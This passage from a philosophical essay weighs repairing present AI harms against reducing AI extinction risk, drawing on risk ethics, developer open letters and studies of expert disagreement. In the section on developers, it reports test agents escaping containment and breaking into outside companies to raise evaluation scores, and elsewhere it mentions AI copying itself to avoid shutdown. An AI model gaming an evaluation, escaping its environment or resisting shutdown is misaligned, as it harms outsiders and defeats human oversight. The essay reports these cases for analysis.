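| Ten times the weight | Should fund B, which leads by 2.8 to 1 | Should fund B, which leads by 28 to 1 |
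| Limit on conduct | Must stop the harm, and may fund B if money is left | May fund B |

Most people who accept limits on conduct think that high enough stakes can override them. Greaves and MacAskill use this idea to argue that if the option with the best long-term prospects is best overall, we ought to choose it. Mogensen's *Staking Our Future* calls this a stakes-sensitivity argument. The original Programme B saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which makes the stakes large, but it will almost certainly save nobody. It sounds much less reasonable to tell 1,000 people that the agency will keep taking their money for a one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe than to tell them that a flood is coming. If the programme instead cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, the case for a temporary override would be strong.

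Overriding a duty to repair also doesn't cancel it. If a fund delays repair, the victims keep their claim and may be owed something for the delay. So if B had to come first this year, A's beneficiaries would have a special claim on next year's budget. They would have no such claim if the only issue were the amount of good done, because a fund that passes over a smaller benefit for a larger one has nothing to make up.

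### Who holds the budget

So we can't say what justice requires of the two-programme fund until we know whose fund it is.

An AI developer that has harmed people owes them repair out of its own money. If a company caused the losses that Programme A addresses, it can't offset them by paying for safety research, just as a factory that poisons a well can't make amends by funding cancer research. It owes this repair only to the people it harmed, not to every victim of AI. Once it had repaired those harms, it would be free to spend the rest of its money on extinction risk.

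A foundation with no part in the harm might still share responsibility, in Young's sense, for unjust structures, and Cordelli would say that wealthy donors are rarely as innocent as they think. Crary also faults longtermists for ignoring where their donors' wealth comes from. A foundation whose money comes from shares in a company that underpays data workers has some reason to help those workers before choosing causes freely. But if the money has no such history, corrective justice gives the foundation no reason to favor A or B, and it has to compare them on other grounds.

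A state is often responsible both for present AI harms and for protecting everybody from catastrophe. Its police make the wrongful arrests, and its agencies run the welfare software. Unlike a private donor, it can raise more money through taxes, so it can seldom claim that it had to choose between repairing those harms and preventing catastrophe. If its welfare agency has taken money unlawfully, the state should return the money and pay for catastrophe prevention from general revenue.

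Repair and prevention also tend to need different people and draw on different money. Judges, lawyers and payment clerks can't easily retrain as researchers on controlling advanced AI, and any damages Lipps wins would come from Fargo or its detective, not from a safety laboratory. These differences make conflicts between repair and prevention less frequent, but they don't settle which should come first when the two compete for the same resources, such as a legislature's time or donors' uncommitted money.

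### Repair after extinction

Those who put extinction first can also reply that nobody can compensate the dead, so if everyone dies, unrepaired injustices will stay unrepaired forever. On this view, anyone who cares about repair should want humanity to survive.

That is true, but it does little to support Programme B. If B cuts extinction risk by one in a million, it raises each victim's chance of living to receive repair by at most one in a million. For Programme A's 1,000 beneficiaries together, that is at most a thousandth of a repaid claim in expectation, whereas A meets all 1,000 claims. The reply would be much stronger if B cut the risk by ten percentage points, which would preserve up to 100 of their claims in expectation, but A would still meet at least ten times as many.

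If we instead counted all the unrepaired injustice in the world, and a billion people had outstanding claims, B would preserve up to 1,000 of those claims in expectation, as many as A would satisfy. But preserving a claim doesn't satisfy it, and most of those billion people might never receive anything. The calculation also treats repair as something to maximise. I don't discharge my debt to you by making it more likely that strangers will pay each other, so an agency that had wronged A's beneficiaries would still owe them their money.

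## The argument that extinction risk is itself unjust

The duty to stop wronging people may also apply to the companies that build advanced AI. Unlike an asteroid strike, extinction caused by AI would result from somebody building the system, probably for profit and without asking most of the people it killed. If exposing people to that danger wrongs them even before any disaster happens, anyone who puts present AI harms first because they are unjust has a similar reason to object to extinction risk.

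### When a risk wrongs people

Suppose a man sells fireworks and stores them in the cellar of the block of flats where he lives. There is never a fire. His neighbours will still be angry when they find out, and most of us would say they are entitled to be, although none of them has lost anything.

It is hard to say what the seller did to his neighbours. He may have worsened their prospects, but if Caspar Hare is right that good odds are worth nothing to someone who dies, bad odds may not harm someone who lives. A better explanation may be that he had too much power over them. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, describe a "republican" theory of freedom on which you dominate people if you have uncontrolled power to interfere with them, whether or not you use it. The theory would have to be extended somewhat to cover the seller, since he doesn't mean to interfere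 with anyone. Still, his neighbours' lives depend on how careful he is, which they can't check.

Both explanations need limits, because every driver endangers pedestrians, and a ban on imposing any risk would make ordinary life impossible. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has proposed that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits that person. Driving roughly passes this test, since most people both create the danger and benefit from the roads. The fireworks seller fails it because he keeps the profit while his neighbours get only the danger.

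Consent can also make a risk acceptable, as when a climber hires a guide. But nobody could get the consent of 8 billion people, and requiring it would give each of them a veto over almost everything. The usual substitute is a law passed by a government that people can vote out. Barrett and Schmidt note that, on common theories, a state is legitimate only if it rules by the consent of the governed or can justify its laws to all the reasonable people it rules. A company has no such legitimacy, and the American government has it, at best, for Americans. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that research on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe assumes we should build it, when we should settle that question first. If so, people should have a say in whether to build it as well as how.

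Nobody could be compensated after an extinction, but a company could in principle pay people beforehand for the risk. Shulman and Thornley use the American road-safety figure of $7 million per life. At that value, raising everyone's risk of death by one in a million would cost $7 per person, or $56 billion in total. Raising it by one percentage point would cost $560 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. Very poor people would accept much less, but that hardly makes the exchange fair.

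The complaint belongs to people who exist, as it does on Finneron-Burns's view. Barrett and Schmidt also consider a general duty to minimise injustice, and point out that it might imply hastening extinction, because there can be no injustice without people. So an advocate of the injustice argument should rely on what developers owe to living people.

### Developers who warn and continue

Unlike the fireworks seller, many AI developers have announced the danger. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories warned of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will accelerate beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They said that competition discourages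 any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for setting the pace deliberately, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter with a count of 1,224 signatures and reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. He also passed on a rough tally of signatories by company: 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Some signatories went well beyond the letter. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse, at about 40%.

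A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped a closed environment during testing. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents broke into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on an evaluation. Lawmakers called recent behaviour of this kind a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). These incidents show little about the probability of extinction, but they do show that a developer's tests can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part.

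Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the July incident as a reason to slow progress, though he still expected it to seem fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book calling for a global ban on advanced AI, thinks the letter is too soft. In comments Mowshowitz reprints, he says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a more than 90% chance. He says that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the bridge would close immediately.

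The best defence of continuing to develop AI is that stopping would not make people safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and is not fixed as it would be in a roll of "grim cosmic dice". He argues that good choices can make the risk very small, and that a careful company can pull its rivals towards better practice. He considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

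If that is right, Anthropic may not be wronging anyone. Under Unruh's proposal, there is no especially strong objection to an action that raises nobody's risk. If another tenant would otherwise have filled the cellar with badly stored fireworks, a more careful seller who takes the space first makes the neighbours safer.

But every company can say this about its rivals, and the least careful of them must be wrong. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial pressure increases the danger, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position is a poor judge of whether its participation makes everyone safer. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational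 for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

The complaint therefore makes more sense against the companies as a group, and against the governments that could bind them all. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI's catastrophic risks.

Developers' statements about the danger are also weaker evidence of it than they seem, because we learn a lot about a developer from what he believes but only a little about the risk. Someone who fires what he believes is a loaded gun at a stranger acts terribly, even if the gun is empty and the stranger was never in danger. Likewise, a developer who believes there is a 40% chance of disaster and continues for the money is acting badly, even if the true risk is negligible.

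### Who bears the risk and who gains

Extinction would kill rich and poor alike, but the profits from AI and the decisions about it are much less evenly spread. Karpf reports that Anthropic has boasted of a $30 trillion market for its products, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* says that xAI, Elon Musk's company, raised $20 billion in one funding round. A farmer in Malawi would die in the same catastrophe as the shareholders, though she owns no part of either company and has no vote in the country whose government the open letter addressed.

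The developers partly agree that this is a problem. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named AI companies themselves as a tier of risk because of their data centres, expertise and influence over enormous numbers of users. In September he wrote that society must have a say in how people use the technology, but neither remark gives the farmer a way to refuse.

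The unfairness would be worse in a catastrophe that left survivors. Barrett and Schmidt observe that the burdens of pandemics fall mostly on disadvantaged people, and the burdens of an AI disaster short of extinction could easily fall the same way.

Some scholars from poorer countries object to this use of their interests. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, co-written by the Ghanaian philosopher Caesar Atuire, warned that talk of annihilation makes algorithmic bias look trivial. The Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020) that AI built in the West often suits African problems badly, holds back local products and leaves the continent dependent on foreign software. Like the injustice argument, both complaints are about who controls AI and whom it serves, but they concern harms that people already experience.

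If it is wrong to impose a risk on the world's poor without their consent, they should have a say in what to do about it. They may well decide that wages for data workers matter more to them than small cuts in the risk. Asking them could therefore strengthen the case for Programme A, which is a problem for anyone who invokes them in support of Programme B. Even so, their concern with other problems doesn't give a developer permission to endanger them.

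### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down could also hurt the worse off, if AI would have helped them. Shaping AI, a website on how AI could benefit the public, describes tools that would improve nurses' skills where doctors are scarce and multilingual systems that would give people in low- and middle-income countries better access to education and information.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a much bolder version of this argument. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, he says, so building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy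 of 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, and launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, then launching increases life expectancy when:

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives instead of more than a thousand, the limit would fall to 33%, still far above most estimates of the risk.

Waiting is usually better than either extreme, because safety research can reduce the risk in the meantime. The best delay balances the lives that safer AI would save against the deaths during the wait. Applying Bostrom's formula to people with different life expectancies shows how their interests diverge. The table assumes the risk falls by a fifth each year.

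| Risk if launched now | Best delay for someone with 10 years left | With 40 years left | With 60 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 5 weeks | 1.8 years |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 4.9 years |
| 50% | 2.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.0 years |

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly until then and pausing for a few months or years before full deployment. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military programmes, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

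He argues that giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay further, because the old and the sick can't wait, and the poor and miserable have less to lose and more to gain. Poor countries have younger populations, but people there still have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries.

This argument depends on who would get the benefits. Bostrom leaves most questions of distribution aside, and in his model everyone gets the 1,400 years. If the new medicine reached a poor person late and added only five years to the 40 she has left, she would be better off with a launch now than with no launch ever only if the risk were below 11%. AI tools that assist nurses or translate may not need superintelligence, in which case a pause on the most powerful systems needn't delay them.

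It also depends on how we give priority. Suppose we judge by outcomes, measure lifetime well-being in years lived, and give someone with half as much well-being four times the weight. An early death then counts heavily, and the centuries beyond an ordinary lifespan count for very little. For a 70-year-old with 15 years left, launching now is still better than never launching if the risk is below about 81%. For a 33-year-old with 40 years left, the limit is 44%. For a five-year-old with 70 years left, it is only 6%, whereas under Bostrom's simple model it is 95%. Bostrom also gives extra years somewhat less weight as life gets longer, but that weight falls much less steeply than it does here.

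A related objection, which he calls the "full cup", is that living much beyond seventy adds little because the person has already had a full life. This would favour longer delays, since the young would have the most to lose. He replies that old age seems less worth extending only because it usually brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence could remove. That seems right, but the five-year-old's complaint doesn't depend on the full cup, only on dying at five being much worse than dying at seventy.

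In a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that people care about more than how long they themselves live, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. A respondent agreed, adding that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for elderly parents favours speed.

Another problem with the surgery comparison is that a patient can refuse. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, and writes that Amodei has more influence than almost anyone on whether he reaches 65. A surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs him even if the operation was a good bet. But if Bostrom's estimates are right, the risk works to nearly everyone's advantage, which was Hansson's test. The injustice argument then has to rest on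 consent alone, which makes it an argument for letting people decide, and they might accept the gamble.

None of this counts against safety research that doesn't slow AI down, because in Bostrom's model a lower risk at any given date is better for everyone. So if Programme B funds such research, the objection about delay doesn't apply to it.

### Wrongs that may never cause harm

Even if developers are wronging everyone, it doesn't follow that extinction risk should come before present harm. A drunk driver wrongs the people on the road even if he gets home safely, but if he hits a cyclist, he has done something worse and owes far more. Similarly, Fargo's police wronged Angela Lipps by putting her at risk when they began relying on face matches, but they did something worse when they had her jailed.

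The appeal to domination doesn't remove this difference. An AI company may have unchecked power over people's lives, but so does a police force that uses face recognition without supervision. The police have already used that power on innocent people.

Who is choosing also matters. If developers create the danger, they should pay to reduce it, just as the fireworks seller should pay for a safe warehouse. A public fund could then leave research on controlling AI to the developers and spend its own money on Programme A. If the developers don't pay, the fund faces its original choice again, and since the fund isn't imposing the risk, it has no special duty to end that risk.

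The injustice argument has more force for a legislature, because a legislature can forbid people to endanger others without having to fund anything. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* claimed in March 2025 that existing rules dealt piecemeal with matters such as discrimination and privacy and did not address AI as an existential threat. Some American states have since passed laws on the most advanced systems. Where rules on that threat are still missing, writing them may be a better use of legislators' time than adding to existing rules, even if a wrongful arrest is worse than any one person's exposure to the risk.

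How bad that exposure is depends mostly on the size of the risk. Raising the chance of extinction by one percentage point shortens the expected life of everyone alive by about four months, a little less than the time Lipps spent in jail. Her complaint is stronger because her loss was certain and came with other losses, but the two complaints are close enough in strength that 8 billion of the weaker kind should count for a great deal. If the chance rises by only one in a million, the expected loss is eighteen minutes per person, and it would be strange to put that before what happened to her.

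## How much of the disagreement is about values and how much about facts

Two councillors disagree about whether to spend a grant on a flood wall or on carers for housebound people. One expects a flood within ten years and the other doesn't. If they would vote the same way once they both accepted an engineer's estimate of the odds, their disagreement was about facts. Otherwise, at least part of it was about values.

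The same test works for AI. A disagreement about whether present harm or extinction risk should come first is about values to the extent that it would remain if both sides agreed on the probabilities, including the probability that a programme makes any difference.

The evidence is indirect because nobody has yet got the two sides to agree on the probabilities. Philosophers have worked out what someone would have to believe to dismiss the far future on values alone, and several studies have recorded what people disagree about when they argue about AI.

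### Rejecting longtermism whatever the facts

Wilkinson counts Alice Crary among the critics who suggest that longtermism would be false even if there were many more future people or much better ways of helping them. Wilkinson answers these critics with a series of impossibility results, each of which proves that they must reject at least one of several plausible principles.

He assumes, in the critics' favor, that we can always benefit everyone alive today for certain, that any attempt to improve the far future has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and that success would change who is born. The critics must still say that even a vast improvement to the far future could never make attempting it better than benefiting everyone alive today.

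His simplest cases leave out risk. Suppose Ann is alive today. In one world she has a great life, and two people born later, Bo and Cy, have okay lives. In another, Ann has an okay life, and two different people, Di and Ed, have great lives. Critics deny that the second world is better. The first is better for Ann and worse for nobody, since Bo and Cy would not otherwise exist.

In another world, Ann and Bo have great lives and Cy has an okay one. This is better than the first world, because Bo gains and nobody loses. Like the world with Di and Ed, it has two great lives and one okay life, so these two worlds are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. The world with Di and Ed is therefore better than the first, which the critics denied.

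The critics can reply that it matters who has which life, because Ann exists and the others may never exist. Wilkinson therefore gives up the principle that it doesn't matter, and assumes only that we can compare any two worlds with the same number of people.

| | Great lives | Okay lives |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Ann | Bo, Cy |
| World 2 | Di, Ed | Ann |
| World 3 | Bo | Di, Flo |

Only Ann lives in both World 1 and World 2, and she does better in World 1, so the critics say that World 2 is no better. They must likewise say that World 3 is no better than World 2, because of Di, and that World 1 is no better than World 3, because of Bo. If all three are comparable, they must be equally good. But suppose Cy's life in World 1 becomes great. World 1 is then better than before, and so better than World 3. Yet Bo is still the only person in both, and still does better in World 3, so the critics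 have to deny this too. (The argument assumes that the date at which someone lives makes no difference.)

The least bad response may be to say that worlds with different people often can't be compared. But then the critics can't claim that World 1 is better than World 2 either, so they lose their reason for helping Ann first.

Any real attempt to help the far future will probably fail, so Wilkinson also needs arguments about risk. In one, future people who were sure of great lives instead get a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fantastic life and otherwise an okay one. If a fantastic life is more than 1,000 times as far above okay as a great life is, the gamble raises everyone's expected well-being except Ann's, which stays the same. It is hard to call the gamble worse when nobody's prospects are worse. Still, we may doubt that any life could be that good.

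His last argument requires only large numbers of people. Suppose there will be 1,001 times as many future people as present people, and we have a 1 in 1,000 chance of making all their lives great. We then add to both options a lot of uncertainty about something neither can affect, such as how well the ancient Egyptians lived. With enough uncertainty of the right kind, the gamble is more likely than the safe option to reach any given total of value, which makes it better on almost any theory of risk. Since how well the ancient Egyptians lived shouldn't affect our choice, the gamble must have been better even before we added the uncertainty. This argument again assumes that it doesn't matter who has which life, so it won't persuade critics who already reject that assumption.

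These results challenge fewer of the people who prioritise present harms than one might expect, because the results concern which outcomes are better, not what anyone ought to do. An agency that owes money to the victims of its software can agree that funding Programme B would make the world better and still think it must pay them. A contractualist can say much the same about strong individual claims.

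The results also apply poorly to extinction, because every world in the proofs has future people in it. To cover actions that make the future larger as well as better, Wilkinson adds the assumption that an improvement is still an improvement if it also adds one more person with an excellent life. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people can accept this, because it implies only that adding the person does no harm.

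Few people who put present harm first claim they would do so regardless of the facts. Narayanan and Kapoor make their ranking conditional on AI being a normal technology. Wilkinson thinks critics of longtermism do better to dispute the facts, because they can then avoid the problems he describes.

### What podcast guests disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the sources of disagreement in almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, and its host has a technical background in AI. Two language models separately divided each guest's statements about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and made the final decision. The premises were of five types: current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations, which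 say that something is good or bad.

Koçak and colleagues then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. Using the models, they classified 82% of the pairs as real conflicts and searched for the premises that clashed. They also used the models to separate the clashes that would disappear if the speakers settled another one from the root disagreements, which would remain.

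One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is manageable, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee control of a superintelligent system. The models found seven disagreements between them, three of which were root disagreements. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether the usual pattern of inventing countermeasures applies when there is no second chance. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable.

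That pair is fairly typical. Across the whole debate about existential risk, 40.1% of root disagreements were about causal claims, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about current facts, 11.1% about values and 4.0% about definitions. If "facts" includes forecasts and causal claims, as it must in the test above, about 85% of the root disagreements were factual.

One worry is that people rarely state their values, so they wouldn't appear in a transcript. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, and more than 40% of the evaluative premises in their data came from this step. The method also finds values in other debates, such as whether AI companions are good for human relationships, where 29.6% of the roots were evaluative. One guest in that debate pointed to measured reductions in loneliness, and another didn't dispute the measurements but thought a human companion was better.

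Two doctoral students checked the models' summaries of what people had argued and accepted 196 of 200 chains of reasoning without reservation. That is reassuring about the summaries, but the percentages also depend on sorting each clash into "causal" or "evaluative", a harder task that the students didn't check.

Some disagreements don't fit any of the five types. When the models produced an unclear label, Koçak and colleagues counted disputes about whether a probability estimate justifies action as evaluative. They admit that their scheme has no separate category for disagreements about what counts as good evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal to multiply the badness of extinction by its probability is a disagreement of this kind. It is neither a moral view nor a forecast, and the test of agreeing on an estimate doesn't work for someone who thinks no estimate is justified.

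### Forecasters who could not persuade each other

For another study, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023. The worried group were all experts in relevant fields. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events, and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks the participants read, wrote forecasts, argued with each other online and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

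Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* and in a 2025 article in the journal *Risk Analysis*. At the start, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10%, and the worried group's was 25%. By the end, the estimates were 0.12% and 20%. The debate explained little of this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

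The worried group and the sceptics could each summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding didn't explain their disagreement. They also largely agreed about whether powerful AI would arrive. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important thinking tasks by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

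The two groups' estimates were closer for the next thousand years, when the question covered a broader set of disasters, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. The worried group put the chance at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will become dangerous, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks, like Lazar and colleagues, that a priority has to be urgent.

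The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. A few years of news may not settle the disagreement, because the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and the worried group from the fact that the arrival of a cleverer species has often been fatal to others.

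We can work out how much this gap matters for the two-programme example. Suppose Programme B removes one part in 200,000 of whatever extinction risk there is. At the worried group's 20%, that cuts the risk by one in a million, as in the original example. At the sceptics' 0.12%, it cuts the risk by only six in a billion. (The study also counted a permanent collapse of civilisation as an existential catastrophe, which this comparison treats as extinction.)

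| Moral view | If the risk is 20% | If the risk is 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| Add up gains to living people | B leads by 28 to 1 | A leads by 6 to 1 |
| The same, with extra weight for the worse off (gamma 2, judged by outcomes) | B leads by 14 to 1 | A leads by 12 to 1 |
| Add up gains, including those of 100 trillion future people | B leads by 700,000 to 1 | B leads by 4,200 to 1 |
| Refuse to add up tiny claims | A wins | A wins |

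The forecast determines the ranking for people who hold either of the first two views and doesn't affect it for people who hold either of the last two.

The table also shows that, under this test, whether a dispute is about values can depend on which probability the two sides end up agreeing on. Suppose Ruth accepts the 20% estimate and adds up gains to living people, while Sam accepts 0.12% and refuses to add up tiny claims. Ruth chooses B and Sam chooses A. If Ruth persuaded Sam that the risk was 20%, they would still disagree, but if Sam persuaded Ruth that it was 0.12%, she would switch to A and they would agree.

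People can disagree widely about the facts and still agree about what to do. Many of the sceptics found their own forecasts worryingly high. One thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high", and so called for the same policies.

### People missing from both studies

Koçak and colleagues cite the forecasting project as independent evidence that disagreements about AI risk are not mainly moral, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants were asked to estimate a probability, and their answers can't reveal disagreement about what matters. For example, a participant who thought preventing wrongful arrests should come before everything else would have had no occasion to say so.

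The recruitment had a similar effect. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism community suggested the worried participants. The sceptics were there because they thought the risk was low. No one joined to represent the view that present harm should come first, so we can't learn from the project what people who hold that view would say if they came to accept a 20% risk.

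A few of the podcast's guests did hold this view. Andrew Ng, for example, concluded that talk of aligning superintelligent AI distracts from immediate problems such as lost jobs. Koçak and colleagues' catalogue of arguments about existential risk includes four based on more immediate harms or on the complaint that extinction draws attention away from them. Together, these four account for 11 of the 216 entries. Bias and discrimination came up in 50 of the guests' conclusions, compared with 209 for existential risk, and the topic was not among the three debates that the study analysed in detail.

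The design also makes disputes about priorities hard to detect. Koçak and colleagues compared only conclusions on the same topic, so they never compared someone who fears extinction with someone who fears biased software. A guest who thinks AI is already ruining lives but won't kill everyone counts as an optimist about extinction. The researchers then used the models to look for disagreement between that guest and pessimists over how likely extinction is. They also told the models to ignore differences of emphasis, but a disagreement over how to rank two real problems is mostly a difference of emphasis.

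The models paired Ng's conclusion, for example, with the economist Paul Krugman's view that current automation is no worse a threat than earlier changes. They first classified the two as conflicting, but then found no premises that clashed. Krugman was talking about how many jobs were disappearing, and Ng about which problems deserve attention. The method therefore recorded no underlying disagreement, even though the question was what should come first.

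The debate about jobs did include a disagreement about values of the relevant kind. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI would eliminate jobs, and partly disagreed about whether the gains would spread. They also disagreed about whether a change that is good on average calls for urgent help for the people it harms, which is close to the dispute about adding up gains and losses. Such disagreements may be unusual, though, because only 6.7% of root disagreements about jobs were about values.

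Disagreements about the likelihood of extinction are probably mostly about facts, which is almost what one would expect from the question. We can infer much less from this about the people who rank present harm first, some of whom might do so whether they thought extinction likely or unlikely.

### What researchers and the public say

Surveys come closer to asking about priorities, but they usually mix values with forecasts. In a March 2026 survey, only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. A researcher might name something else because she thinks extinction is very unlikely, because she expects it to be a problem only after 2100, or because she thinks it matters more to help people whom AI is already harming. Her answer would not show which reason she had. And because researchers named only their greatest worry, most of them could still be quite worried about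 existential risk.

In Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Field found two clusters of opinion, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Those are beliefs about how AI works, which supports a factual explanation of the disagreement. But the survey concentrated on safety concepts and objections to safety research, so it was unlikely to find two groups who share a forecast but differ over who should get priority.

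Field also found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, but people also tend not to read about problems they have already dismissed.

Psychologists have done better at separating values from facts by telling people what to assume. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) adapted Parfit's comparison of two wars, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people thought extinction was the worst outcome. But fewer than a quarter thought, as Parfit did about his own version, that the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from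 nobody to 80%.

Those answers were easy to change. When Schubert and colleagues asked people to consider the long-term consequences, about half thought the last step was the worse one. When the researchers said that humanity would otherwise have a very good future, about three-quarters did. So what looks like indifference to future people may partly be a failure to think about them, or an assumption that their lives won't be very good, rather than a settled moral view. But reminding people of one consideration and not others, such as the needs of people who are already badly off, may steer their answers.

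In a later study, *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked Americans more directly about priorities. Respondents typically put the chance of human extinction this century at about 5%, and said it would have to be about 30% before preventing it should be the world's highest priority. This comes much closer to measuring values because it shows how the ranking would change with the probability. Most respondents did not think preventing extinction should come first, even though a 5% chance that 8 billion people die amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

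But the 30% figure isn't purely a measure of values. Respondents may have doubted that anyone could do much about extinction, and the question didn't specify how much the risk would fall. They were also members of the public judging extinction from any cause, so we don't know how somebody like Timnit Gebru or Geoffrey Hinton would answer.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

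In *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay for the magazine *Noema*, Blake Richards and three other AI researchers argued that extinction is unlikely and complained that talk of it distracts from present harm. The complaint about distraction, like the other strategic reasons, is a factual claim, and Koçak and colleagues classed a dispute of this kind as causal.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, in the University of Zurich study that found the public more worried about present harms. In three experiments with about 10,800 people in total, some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, some read about its immediate harms, and others read about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias and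 misinformation.

The experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the argument, on which the public can worry about only one thing at a time. But people can become more worried about two things without giving anything up, while a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings can't add an eleventh. The experiments also measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not what years of warnings about extinction have done to grants, newspaper coverage or laws.

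That would be difficult to test, partly because total interest in AI has grown so much. Suppose present harms received 80% of the attention legislators gave to AI before the extinction statement of 2023, and 50% afterwards, while total attention tripled. Their share would have fallen sharply, but they would be getting nearly twice as much attention as before. To show that talk of extinction distracted from present harms, researchers would need to estimate how much attention those harms would have received without it.

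Even if talk of extinction clearly drew attention away from present harm, the distraction argument would be incomplete. Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat it as one of three common objections that philosophers had rarely examined carefully. If a doctor stops treating a sprained wrist to deal with a heart attack, nobody says that the heart attack distracted her, because it deserved her attention more. Likewise, talk of extinction distracts from present harm only if present harm deserved the attention more, and the argument can't by itself show that it did.

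The effects of extinction warnings can matter to someone who hasn't decided whether extinction risk or present harm is the worse problem. If the warnings had taken money from work on present harms and achieved nothing for safety, even the people who fear extinction most would have a strong practical reason to want fewer of them.

### How values and beliefs affect each other

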